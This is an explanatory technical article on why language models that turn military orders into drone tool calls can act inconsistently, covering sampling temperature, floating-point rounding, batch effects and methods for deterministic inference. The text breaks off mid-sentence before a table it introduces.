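# Why a language model can turn the same military order into different actions

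## How an order becomes an action, and where chance enters

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing until it predicts well what comes next, and it then produces text one small piece at a time. Developers also use such models to operate other software. The model turns a person's written request, in ordinary language, into a command that a machine can execute. Researchers now do this with drones and robots. This appeals to armed forces because one person could direct many aircraft by talking to them.

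A language model can turn the same order into different commands. This is a problem because testing, approval and accident investigation all depend on a machine doing the same thing whenever it gets the same input. A language model does so only under conditions that are hard to arrange, because of the steps that turn the order into a command.

### From an order to a tool call

*Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of language-guided robots, describes the simplest arrangement. A developer gives the model a description of the drone's commands, and the model turns "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into waypoints without any special training. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes a more guarded arrangement, in which a server offers 98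 drone functions to models from several companies. The model can only request a function by name, with arguments, and the server checks the request before passing anything on to the aircraft. Such a request is called a tool call, or function call. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide has developers define each tool with a schema, a formal list of the arguments the tool takes.

In an invented example, a duty officer types the order "Watch the bridge until 0600" to a system that controls one surveillance drone. The system's language model can call either loiter(area, until), which keeps the drone circling over one place, or patrol(route, until), which flies it back and forth along a line. A reading is the structured command that the model takes the order to mean, and a call to either tool is a defensible reading of this order. A run is one complete pass of the order through the system.

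Before the model receives the order, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. "Bridge" is probably one token, and "0600" may well be two or more. The order is a very small part of the input, which also includes standing instructions, earlier messages, the drone's position and the list of tools. In Ramos Silva and Burke's system, the software sends the descriptions of the 98 tools with every request. These descriptions take up about 22,000 tokens, while the bridge order adds perhaps ten.

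Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary, set out what happens next. From the whole input the model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden vector, which represents the text so far. Every token in the vocabulary has a learned list of the same length. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and adds a constant that belongs to the token. The result is that token's logit, a raw score for how well it would continue the text. Logits can be negative, and they do not add up to anything in particular, so a further step turns them into probabilities:

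$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here z is a token's logit, p is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is.

Suppose the model has begun a tool call and the next token is the function's name. The only candidates are "loiter" and "patrol", and the logit of "loiter" is higher by 1. This gap between the two highest logits is called the margin. At T = 1, the odds in favor of "loiter" are e to the power 1, or about 2.72 to 1, so "loiter" has a probability of about 73% and "patrol" 27%. At T = 0.2, dividing by T increases the margin from 1 to 5, so the odds become 148 to 1 and the probability of "loiter" rises to 99.3%. The formula can't be used at T = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, so software takes the token with the highest logit instead.

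| Temperature | loiter | patrol | Patrols to expect in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 378 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 269 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 119 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 7 |
| 0 | always | never | 0 |

A chance of seven in a thousand is not negligible for an order that people give often. If a unit issued this order every night at T = 0.2, there would be a 49% chance of at least one patrol within a hundred nights. Temperature zero removes the random draw, but it does not make loiter the right reading. If patrol's logit had been a hundredth higher than loiter's, the drone would patrol every time at temperature zero, and its behaviour would not show how close the two logits were.

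To choose a token, the software lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At T = 1, loiter covers the stretch up to 0.731 and patrol covers the rest. The software then generates a pseudo-random number and picks the token whose stretch contains it, so 0.40 gives loiter and 0.90 gives patrol. The generator is an ordinary algorithm that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed yields the same draws, a point Hydari and Iqbal emphasize. Sampled output is therefore repeatable in principle, as long as the model, input, settings and arithmetic all match.

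Having only two candidates is a simplification, and adding more lowers the leader's probability. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, a customer-service agent chooses among four tools, and the best scores 1.15 higher than the second. Against that rival alone it would get 76% at T = 1, but with all four tools included it gets 64%. Many systems also trim the list before the draw. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a chosen share. If that share is 0.7, loiter reaches it alone, so patrol drops out of the bridge example even though the temperature is unchanged.

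### One token can settle the command

The model writes in sequence, and each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next. Once "patrol" is there, the schema calls for a route. The officer mentioned no route, so the model has to supply one:

`loiter(area="bridge", until="0600")`

`patrol(route="east bank to west bank", until="0600")`

A single early token has decided what the drone does all night and has also led the model to invent a detail. (Strictly, the function's name may itself consist of several tokens, in which case the first one that differs is the one that counts.)

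Checking the format does not help here. OpenAI's strict mode makes a model's arguments fit the schema, and both commands above would pass it. Ramos Silva and Burke's server also treats the model as an untrusted commander, asks for confirmation of critical commands and enforces a geofence, a boundary the aircraft may not cross. In 110 simulated tests of the boundary, no aircraft left the permitted zone. But a patrol inside the zone is a legal command. Safeguards of this kind limit the damage from a misread order but do not detect the misreading.

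In newer models the decisive token may come much earlier than the function's name. Many of them write out their reasoning before they act, and according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a user of that model cannot switch the reasoning off. The choice between loiter and patrol may then be settled hundreds of tokens earlier, at a phrase such as "hold over the span" or "cover both approaches". By the time the model reaches the function's name, one option may already have nearly all the probability, so the margin there can be wide even if the earlier choice was close. Anthropic has also removed the option to force a tool call on this model, which allows a third outcome in which the officer gets a written reply and the drone gets no command.

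Users also cannot always choose the temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one developer requested a temperature of 0.1 and posted the resulting error message, which said that the model accepted only the default value of 1. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, lists sampling parameters as removed from Claude Opus 4.7. Anyone who runs a model on their own hardware can still set the temperature, but customers of these two models cannot choose the bottom row of the table.

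### Three sources of variation

Hydari and Iqbal distinguish six layers at which variation can enter an AI agent. Three of them act before a command leaves the model.

The first source of chance is deliberate sampling, the random draw described in the table. Developers include it because varied output is often better, and they can turn it off wherever a temperature setting is available.

The second source of chance is rounding in the serving hardware. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a logit, and on a shared server that order can depend on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that this is why output still varies at temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), a study that compared token probabilities across several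 kinds of processor, found the differences negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Both probabilities in the 73/27 split fall in that range, so rounding can shift the odds when the model samples, as well as decide a near-tie at temperature zero.

The third source is a change in the input, which includes more than the words of the order. Ramos Silva and Burke found that they had to add an explicit tool for waiting. Without one, a model will request take-off and then immediately request flight to a location, and the aircraft flies into the ground before it has gained height. Adding the tool changes the input even when the operator's order stays the same, because the list of tools is part of the input. A battery reading, a retrieved map and the previous night's conversation are also input, and in a system that calls the model repeatedly, the result of each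 command becomes input to the next call.

### The same order, in other words

A commander would rightly treat "Watch the bridge until 0600," "Keep eyes on the bridge till six," and "I want that bridge under observation until 0600 hours" as the same order, because they ask for the same thing. The model receives them as three different sequences of tokens. Different tokens produce a different hidden vector, which produces different logits, and no step in the arithmetic marks the sentences as equivalent. Training pushes a model towards treating similar sentences alike, but does not guarantee it for any particular pair.

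Differences caused by wording alone are repeatable, so chance is not quite the right word for them. Suppose the second wording moves the margin from 1 in favour of loiter to 0.5 in favour of patrol. At temperature zero, which removes the random draw, and with exact arithmetic, which removes rounding differences, the first wording gives loiter every time and the second gives patrol every time. The officer still can't predict the action, because nobody can tell from the two sentences which will produce which.

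Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Stochastic CHAOS* that, in general instruction-following, models that look perfectly reliable on a standard prompt fail with substantial probability when experimenters paraphrase it, reorder it or add noise. Spoken orders add another source of error, because a program must transcribe them before the model can read them. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) ran the same synthetic spoken commands through their system with clean audio and with background noise. In its better configuration, which corrects likely mishearings such as "drone too" for "drone two", the system got both the action and the addressee right for 70.5% of clean commands and 62.9% of noisy ones. The voices were artificial and the model was small, so these percentages may not carry over to other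 systems. But because the commands were identical, the drop of nearly eight points suggests that background noise can change how a system interprets an order.

Engineers have tried to limit the ways an order can be read. *AeroBridge-TTA* (2026), a drone-control system, has a prototype front end that stores a few paraphrases of each task, measures how close an operator's sentence is to each paraphrase, and passes on only the task with the nearest match. Different wordings then produce the same command, provided that each is closest to the right task. Ameri and colleagues allow 13 actions and a fallback called UNKNOWN. "Watch" is not among the 13, though INSPECT and SURVEY are, so the bridge order would still need interpreting. In *UAVGENT* (2026), a framework for controlling groups of drones, the model sorts an instruction into one of three types: stationary, track or search. The bridge order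 would most naturally count as stationary, and there is no patrol type to choose instead. A short menu like this reduces variation because the designer settles, months earlier, a question that the officer may have wanted to leave open or answer differently.

### Three kinds of sameness

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three things people can mean when they ask for a system that "does the same thing every time." The bridge order illustrates each.

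Bitwise determinism, the strictest kind, means that every run of the same input yields identical output, down to the last bit. If an order produces `loiter(area="bridge", until="0600")` once, it produces exactly that on every run, whether the server is busy or idle. This holds only for the exact same input, so a reworded order such as "keep eyes on the bridge" could still produce a different action.

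Distributional stability allows outputs to differ between runs but requires their frequencies to stay the same. If the order yields loiter in 73% of runs and patrol in 27% this week, it should do so next month and on another machine. A system can meet this requirement and still send the drone on patrol on more than a quarter of nights. A software update that moved the split to 60/40 would violate the requirement, though no single run would look unusual.

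Semantic stability means that runs agree in meaning and outcome, even if their wording differs. One run might give `loiter(area="bridge", until="0600")` and the next `loiter(area="the bridge", until="06:00")`. The action is the same if the flight software resolves both to the same circle and the same hour. This is the kind of stability a commander cares about, and the hardest to check, because someone has to decide what counts as the same. Loitering and patrolling may be equivalent if the officer wants a count of vehicles crossing the bridge, but they are clearly not if the drone must stay out of earshot of a village on the east bank. It is unclear from the typed order which case applies. Joshi and colleagues rank semantic and distributional stability above bitwise determinism, which others regard as the proper goal.

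### What anyone answerable for the system has to ask

Whether the machine is a text server, a robot arm or a drone, three practical questions follow.

A tester who runs the bridge order ten times at T = 1 has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one patrol. At T = 0.2, the same chance requires roughly 450 runs, and that is for one wording, one set of tools and one state of the drone. At temperature zero, the tester may see loiter in every run and learn nothing about how close the model was to choosing patrol.

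To certify the system, an authority would have to define what it is approving. For the bridge order, that definition would have to cover the model's version, the temperature, the tool descriptions and a range of wordings, since changing any of them can change how likely the model is to choose each action. The authority would also have to decide what kind of consistency to require and how many patrols in a thousand runs it would accept.

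An investigator who later repeats the order and gets "loiter" has not shown that the drone received "loiter" on the night. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging the full input, the model's output, the parsed command, the tool's response, and every retry and check. To replay the order exactly, the investigator also needs the decoding settings and, if the system sampled, the state of the random generator. The system has to record all of this before an incident occurs.

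## One question asked a thousand times at temperature zero

At temperature zero there is no random draw, so the same request should produce the same text every time. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab tested this by sending Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

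All thousand runs produced the same first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. At token 103, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and 8 with "New York City". The 992 must have split many more times later, since no more than 78 runs produced the same text.

### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Computers store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. It adds 1,230 and 23.4, gets 1,253.4, and has to store 1,250. The digits it loses depend on the size of the running total, so the order of the additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme example with 1e20, which is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. If a computer adds 0.1 to 1e20 and then subtracts 1e20, the answer is 0, because the 0.1 is lost in the first rounding. If it subtracts 1e20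 from 1e20 first and then adds 0.1, the answer is 0.1.

The effect is usually much smaller. The lab's researchers also took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero and added them in 10,000 random orders. They got 102 different totals, all within a ten-quadrillionth of zero.

Language models usually run in a less precise format than the one in that test. Bfloat16, the common choice, has only seven binary digits after the leading one, so the next number it can represent above 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 then rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 comes first, each small number is too small to change the total, which stays at 1. Computing a logit involves a very large number of such additions.

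### The other people on the server

Rounding explains why the order of addition matters, but not why that order should change between two runs of the same request. The common explanation is that the graphics processors, or GPUs, that run most language models work on many parts of a sum in parallel and add the parts as they finish, in an unpredictable order. Yuan and colleagues give this explanation, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their passage to correct it.

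Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, so the lab multiplied the same two matrices of random numbers on a GPU a thousand times, in bfloat16. The result was identical every time, down to the last bit. GPUs do have an operation called an atomic add, whose result can depend on which core finishes first, but generating text with a language model typically doesn't use it. There are usually enough separate sums for each core to compute a whole one, and when the software has to split a sum between cores, it combines the subtotals in a fixed order. Some training operations do use atomic adds, so the common explanation is true of some GPU work, but it doesn't account for the Feynman result.

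The batch changes from run to run. A server that answers many people at once processes their requests in groups because the chip works most efficiently that way, and the size of each group depends on how busy the server is. The batch size sets the shape of the matrices, and the software uses that shape to choose how to add up the numbers. When the batch is large, each core can add up a whole sum. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum into pieces, give them to different cores and then add the subtotals. Adding the same numbers in a different grouping changes the last digits of the logits. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can reverse their order. This is called a token flip, and the model then continues a different text.

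Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated the middle of this chain with a matrix multiplication. The researchers multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, then repeated the calculation with 2,047 other rows alongside. Mathematically, the other rows don't affect the first row's result, yet the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The entries ran up to 1,000 and their products largely cancel, which exaggerates the rounding error. Each version gave the same answer every time they repeated it.

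If the same requests arrived in the same grouping, the server would return exactly the same answers. But the officer who orders a watch on the bridge can't see or control the other requests, so the result looks random to the officer. The server lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on which or how many other requests share its batch. When the lab repeated the Feynman test with routines written to have this property, all thousand texts were identical, which is strong evidence for the diagnosis.

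A drone that carries its own model and handles one order at a time would avoid this cause, as long as nothing else in its software changed. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of such changes. Replacing the library for a central part of the computation with another that implements the same mathematics altered the text on 39 to 55% of prompts at temperature zero, depending on the model. Repeated runs with the same library differed on fewer than 1%. Turning on prefix caching, in which the server stores and reuses its work on an opening that many requests share, altered the text on 30 to 52%. An operator would want to cache an opening like the 22,000 tokens of tool descriptions in Ramos Silva and Burke's drone server.

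Verma's measurements of the batch effect show that a small test can mislead. Verma ran one prompt through an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model in five settings: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. Only the batch of 8 gave a different text, starting at token 58. When Verma ran all five settings five more times, the model produced the same text every time. The repeated runs also covered two mixture-of-experts models, which, like Qwen3-235B, send each token through only some of their parts. These varied at least as much as the ordinary eight-billion-parameter model, and one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, usually gave four different texts across the five settings. Verma suggests that a tiny rounding difference may send a token to a different part of the model, but did not record the routes, and the models also differed in size.

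### Counting flips one step at a time

Comparing finished texts shows that a flip happened, but it is a poor way to measure how often flips happen, because everything after the first one differs anyway. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, instead gave a model fixed passages and checked which token it would have chosen next at each position, so that a flip at one position couldn't affect the next. They ran each passage alone and recorded the top logits, then ran it alone again as an identity control to check that repetition by itself changed nothing. Then they ran it in a batch of 32.

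The test used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model by current standards, and covered 32,640 steps. The identity control produced no flips, here or in any other valid run reported, which fits the claim that the same computation in the same shape gives the same result. Batching produced 62 flips, a rate of 0.19%. All of them happened among the 1,405 steps (4.3% of the total) with a margin below 0.05, and about one in 23 of those steps flipped.

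Another of their tables gives 45 flips for what appears to be the same test, with the same model, number format, batch size and number of steps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty do not explain the difference, but it may come from their use of two NVIDIA chips, the T4 and the newer L4. The 45 flips come from the L4. The 62 flips probably come from the T4, because the largest shift in margin they report with that count is 0.086, which matches the value they give elsewhere for the older generation of chip. The typical size of the shift was almost the same on both chips, so a change of hardware alone seems to have moved the count by more than a quarter.

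Number format had a much larger effect. On the L4 the researchers repeated the test in three formats:

| Format | Binary digits after the leading one | Smallest shift in margin | Flips in 32,640 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 23 | 0.000001 | 0 |
| float16 | 10 | 0.0078 | 45 |
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.0625 | 320 |

The smallest shift is the distance between neighbouring values that the format can represent at the size of these logits. Bfloat16 has three fewer binary digits of precision than float16, so its steps are 2³, or 8, times as large, and the measured ratio was exactly 8. In bfloat16 a logit near 10 can be 10, 10.0625 or 10.125 but nothing in between, so exact ties are possible. The margin limit of 0.05 therefore applies only to the float16 test. In a later bfloat16 test on mathematics problems, the same researchers saw flips at margins of 0.5, and at 0.875 in one version of the model.

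Yuan and colleagues observed a flip of this kind in a reasoning model running in bfloat16. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a logit margin of about 0.125, or two steps of the format. In the other, they were practically tied at 46.64% and 46.65%, and the model chose "have".

The same team compared a reasoning model's answers to 500 mathematics problems across twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. More than 90% of the answers diverged somewhere in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in float32. Float32 therefore doesn't guarantee identical answers, even though there were zero flips in a test of 32,640 steps. Few operators use it because it roughly doubles the memory and computing time.

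Larger models in bfloat16 flip at rates close to the 0.98% that 320 flips represent. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested five models with one to fourteen billion parameters on mathematics and programming tasks, counting only the steps before the first divergence in each answer. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of steps flipped. In the four ordinary models, the token chosen in the other batch was always among the top three candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model, about 10% of the flips involved a token from outside the top 50, so a near-tie between two leading candidates does not explain every flip.

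Whether prompts are batched at all seems to matter more than the size of the batch. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty varied the size from 2 to 64, and the typical shift changed by only 3%. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics, probably because the software adds numbers the same way for all three. However, Yuan and colleagues found more variation in small batches, while *Beyond Reproducibility* found more in large ones. The three studies measured different quantities on different hardware, so an operator can't yet rely on a rule such as "keep the batches small".

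### Shapes at which the variation disappears

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also found settings in which batching changed nothing. With passages of 256 tokens, batching shifted the margin at about 54% of steps. With passages of 512 tokens, it caused no shifts at any of the three batch sizes they tried. With passages of 320 and 384 tokens, it shifted the margin at about 54% of steps in batches of 8 and 16, but at none in a batch of 32. Where nothing shifted, the software presumably uses the same method of adding whether the request runs alone or in a batch. Nobody designed it to do so, and the researchers warn that they have not tested whether the pattern is stable. On an Apple chip, the same kind of operation gave identical results at every size they checked.

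Someone testing a command system with prompts that all happened to be 512 tokens long would see perfect repeatability and might approve it. But the length of a real prompt changes with every message and position report. A flip rate reported without its sequence length, batch size and chip is a poor guide to how another installation will behave.

### Training a model to be less undecided

If flips happen at small margins, a developer could try to train the small margins away. This was the main purpose of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's study. They took small models and trained them further with an added penalty:

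$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \cdot \max(0,\ m - (\ell^{(1)} - \ell^{(2)}))$$

The first term is the usual training loss, which rewards the model for predicting the text correctly. The second looks at the two highest logits. If the margin between them is already at least m, the penalty is zero. If it is smaller, the penalty grows with the shortfall, and λ sets how much that counts. The researchers set m to twice the size that 99.9% of the measured shifts stay below, on the argument that the leading logit might fall by that much while its rival rises by the same amount. (They had measured shifts in the margin itself, which already combine both movements, so the doubling is more cautious than the argument requires. In their tests it still gave the best return for the damage done to the model's predictions.)

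They compared this with ordinary further training on the same mathematics problems. The share of answers that differed between running a problem alone and running it in a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, and the number of flips fell from 197 to 128. Accuracy on the full set of 1,319 problems fell from 35.9% to 33.1%, about 38 fewer correct answers. Wider target margins reduced accuracy more.

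The training made flips rarer but did not make the remaining ones harder to trigger. Half of them still happened at margins of 0.125 or more, as before, because the rounding comes from the hardware, which the training doesn't change. The benefit was also limited to the kind of text the model had trained on, so a model trained on mathematics problems was no steadier on programming tasks. None of the models in these experiments had more than about half a billion parameters, and for some families, such as GPT-2, the penalty made matters worse before it helped.

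Another problem with using the penalty for orders is that it rewards the model for committing to a token, whether or not that token is right. "Watch the bridge until 0600" has two defensible readings, and a narrow margin between "loiter" and "patrol" accurately reflects that. Training that widens the margin would make the drone more consistent, but it would also remove the only sign of the ambiguity from the model's output.

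### From a rate per token to a rate per command

A per-step rate becomes a chance per command if each step has the same probability q of a flip and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one flip in n tokens is then

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With q at 0.19%, a 30-token command has a 5.5% chance of at least one flip, and a 200-token text has about a 32% chance. At the bfloat16 rate of 0.98%, the chances are 26% and 86%. By this arithmetic, a model that reasons for hundreds of tokens before issuing a command would almost always flip at least one token.

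The formula works well as an average. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's mathematics test, the baseline model flipped 197 times over 256 answers averaging 119 tokens, a rate of about 0.65% per step. At that rate, the formula predicts that 53.8% of the answers will diverge, which is the share that did. The match is partly luck, since the answers varied in length, but it shows that the formula's estimates are plausible.

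The 5.5% figure is an average over many orders, and it is much less reliable for a single order because the risk is not spread evenly over the tokens. In the Feynman test, a rate of 0.19% per token would have made about 18% of the runs diverge within the first 102 tokens. None did, and then eight diverged at a single token. The 0.19% comes from a much smaller model, but no constant rate would produce that pattern. An order may flip often if it has a near-tie at a decisive token, and will hardly ever flip if it has no near-tie. The true figure for the bridge order could therefore be close to zero or several times higher than 5.5%.

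Repeated runs aren't independent. Under the same load, the server makes the same rounding errors each time. Ten trials run one request at a time on a quiet test machine therefore amount to a single trial, and they don't show what the system will do when the server is busy.

The 0.19% rate may also be too high or too low for commands. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured it on Wikipedia text, where many continuations are plausible, and they warn that flip statistics from general prose and from a practical task are not comparable. The rate could be lower for tool calls, which consist largely of brackets, argument names and the later parts of words. One token has nearly all the probability in those places, and *Beyond Reproducibility* shows that rounding barely changes such probabilities. But reasoning models write a lot of free text before the call, and Yuan and colleagues found that the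 top two candidate tokens in these models are often very close in probability, which could make flips more common.

Long outputs are riskier because they contain more steps. In *MarginGate*, Chu and colleagues compared a model's stored internal values with those of a reference run and found a small, flat difference until the first flip. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the difference then jumped to more than 40 times its earlier level. These measurements contradict Yuan and colleagues' description of rounding errors as accumulating while a model writes. Before the first flip, token 500 is therefore no more likely to flip than token 5 with the same margin.

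### Flips that change nothing

Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so both versions of the sentence are true. Many flips are like this. When Verma compared answers to mathematics problems with prefix caching on and off, the text differed on 34 to 47% of problems, but average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in all three models. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar or slightly larger share went from wrong to right. Verma did not run the same comparison for batching. A stable average is reassuring to someone running a benchmark, but less so to a commander, because a correct action on one night doesn't cancel a wrong one on another.

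A model's decision whether to comply may change more easily than its other answers. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that changing the batch altered the label on 0.51% of the safety items, which test whether a model refuses a request, and on 0.14% of the items that test ability. But the labels came from an automatic scorer, and when the researchers read 63 of the suspected changes, only 17 were real changes of behaviour. Most of the rest were artifacts of the scoring, such as a refusal in different words.

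A count of differing texts also treats a flip that only rewords an argument the same as a flip from "loiter" to "patrol". The margin at the tokens that decide the action is more useful, and a tester can read it from a single run if the system provides its logits. *Beyond Reproducibility* similarly suggests that one run's token probabilities may be enough to estimate how exposed a model is.

The margin needed to prevent a flip depends on the model. The invented example in the previous section had a margin of 1 between loiter and patrol. That would have been wide enough in Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's small models, where they saw no flip above 0.875. It would not have been safe in the eight-billion-parameter Llama model that Chu and colleagues tested. They had to recheck every step with a margin below 4 before the model gave identical answers throughout their test, and rechecking only those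 below 2 still left some differences.

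## Making the output identical, and what that does and does not fix

Engineers can stop rounding differences from changing a model's text by fixing the order in which the chip adds numbers, by checking the text against a repeatable calculation and correcting it, or by computing with more digits. All three methods take extra time, and none ensures that the model interprets an order correctly.

### Fixing the order of addition

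A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Thinking Machines Lab found that only three kinds of kernel need rewriting to make a model batch-invariant, because the others treat each number separately and add nothing up. The three are matrix multiplication, normalization and attention. Normalization rescales each token's list of numbers, and attention combines information from all the tokens so far.

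Normalization is the easiest operation to fix. The lab's version never splits a row of numbers between cores, even if this leaves some cores idle. Cores are idle only when the batch is small, and a small batch finishes quickly anyway.

Matrix multiplication is a further complication because the chip multiplies in tiles, and its instructions for different tile sizes add the numbers in different orders. The lab therefore compiles one configuration and uses it for every shape of matrix, which wastes capacity on small batches.

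Attention is the hardest operation to fix because the server must also add numbers in the same order however it splits up a request. To process the 1,000th token, the model adds contributions from 1,000 positions. The server stores values for earlier positions in the KV cache. If it reads a 1,000-token prompt in one pass, none of those positions is in the cache yet. If it is writing one token at a time, 999 of them are. Common software adds the cached and new positions separately, in blocks. With a block size of 32, 80 cached positions take three blocks and 48 new ones take two, whereas the same 128 positions together would fill exactly four. The lab's kernel keeps the order the same by writing the new values into the cache first and adding everything from there.

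A long sum also needs several cores. The usual method works out how many pieces it needs and divides the sum evenly, so 1,000 positions might become four pieces of 250 in one run and be divided differently in the next. The lab instead fixes the size of each piece. With a size of 256, the 1,000 positions always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

With these kernels, the thousand Feynman answers came out identical. To test their speed, the lab had an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. This took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels. Improving the attention kernel cut the time to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the standard software. The lab had put little effort into speed, and it attributes much of the slowdown to the software it fitted the kernels into.

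Estimates of the slowdown differ widely. For matrix multiplication alone, the lab reports a loss of about 20% against NVIDIA's own library. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) tested the same kernel at the matrix sizes of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and measured a peak of 194 trillion operations per second, against 527 for NVIDIA's library, a loss of 63%. They attribute the gap to features of newer chips that NVIDIA's library uses and the lab's kernel does not. They also ran complete workloads on SGLang, a widely used server program, and found that its deterministic mode, which is built on such kernels, reduced throughput by 24 to 36%.

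The slowdown is larger on a busy server. At 18 requests per second, the median request took 10.6 seconds in SGLang's deterministic mode and 2.84 seconds in its normal mode, and the slowest 1% took at least 71 seconds, compared with 17 in normal mode. The slowdown also affects users who did not ask for identical output, because all requests in a batch go through the same kernels. In another test, ten ordinary requests produced a total of 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh raised this to 931. When the eleventh request required deterministic output, the total fell to about 415. If a headquarters used one server for both reading orders and routine paperwork, requiring repeatable output for the orders would therefore slow down all of the paperwork.

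### Writing first and checking afterwards

Gond and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, designed LLM-42 to avoid that shared penalty. The server writes 32 to 64 tokens at full speed, in whatever batch is running, then feeds them back through the same model as a block. Checking is much faster than writing because the tokens already exist, so the model can compute what should follow all of them at once. The block always has the same number of tokens, with padding if the answer ends early, so the kernels always add in the same order.

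Suppose the fast pass begins the bridge command with "patrol" and the checking pass has "loiter" there. The server keeps everything before the mismatch, replaces "patrol" with "loiter", discards everything after it, and resumes writing from there. It also replaces the fast pass's cache entries with those from the checking pass, since the cached values can differ slightly even when the tokens match. Each check yields at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck. The server releases a token only after checking it.

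The checked token becomes the official answer only because it comes out the same every time. It is no more likely to be correct than the unchecked one, because both passes round their results. In a near-tie, the checking pass may well rank the tokens in the opposite order from exact arithmetic.

Checking takes up to 0.75 milliseconds per token for very short blocks and 0.05 for blocks of 512 tokens, but a mismatch early in a long block wastes all the tokens after it. The server had to regenerate 6.8% of its tokens with blocks of 32 and 46% with blocks of 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short blocks from several requests together, such as eight blocks of 32. With eleven requests running, one of which required identical output, their system produced 911 tokens per second, close to the 931 of the unprotected server. When every request required identical output, it was still faster than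 SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other.

LLM-42's guarantee holds only if the kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a block of fixed size. NVIDIA's matrix multiplication does this, but one common method of combining partial sums from several GPUs does not, so an operator who spreads a model over several chips has to choose another. LLM-42 also can't reuse stored work on an opening that many requests share, because it adds numbers in one order when reading a prompt and in another when writing. On Ramos Silva and Burke's drone server, the model would therefore have to reread 22,000 tokens of tool descriptions for every order.

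Chu and colleagues' MarginGate system recalculates only some steps. About one step in a hundred flips, mostly when the margin is small, so the server checks the margin after each step and does a repeatable recalculation only if it is below a threshold. If the recalculated token differs, the server substitutes it and replaces the cache entry for that position. Earlier entries can stay because the stored values do not drift before a flip. In a trial where the researchers told the system where the flips were, an average of one replacement per answer was enough to make the eight-billion-parameter Llama model's output identical.

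Without that information, the result depends on the threshold. For the same Llama model on mathematics problems, a threshold of 0.5 meant checking 4% of steps, and 97.5% of answers matched the reference. A threshold of 2 meant checking 12%, and 98.3% matched. A threshold of 4 meant checking 18.56%, and all answers matched, but this took 29% more time than running the unprotected model. Checking every step with LLM-42 took 64.6% more time.

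This guarantee is weaker than that of LLM-42. Chu and colleagues first measured how far batching moved any logit on a set of trial prompts, and the largest shift was 0.91. Two logits moving in opposite directions by that much could reverse a margin of at most about 1.8, but a threshold of 2 still missed some flips, so the trial prompts had not produced the largest shifts. The final threshold of 4 is the smallest that left no differences in the test. The reported match rates are all multiples of one in 120, which suggests that the test had about 120 answers. If so, and if the answers were independent, a true failure rate of 2.5% could still have produced no mismatches about one time in twenty. The researchers also applied the threshold to three other kinds of text, including programming tasks and ordinary chat, but for those they report only the running time, not whether the answers matched.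 An operator would have to recalibrate the threshold on real orders.

The saving also depends heavily on the model and on how busy the server is. For the Llama model, the added time rose from 29% in batches of 8 to 74% in batches of 64. LLM-42 added 107% there, so MarginGate was still cheaper, though no longer cheap. The differences between models were larger, as these timings in batches of 8 show. All of them come from Chu and colleagues' tests on the same type of GPU:

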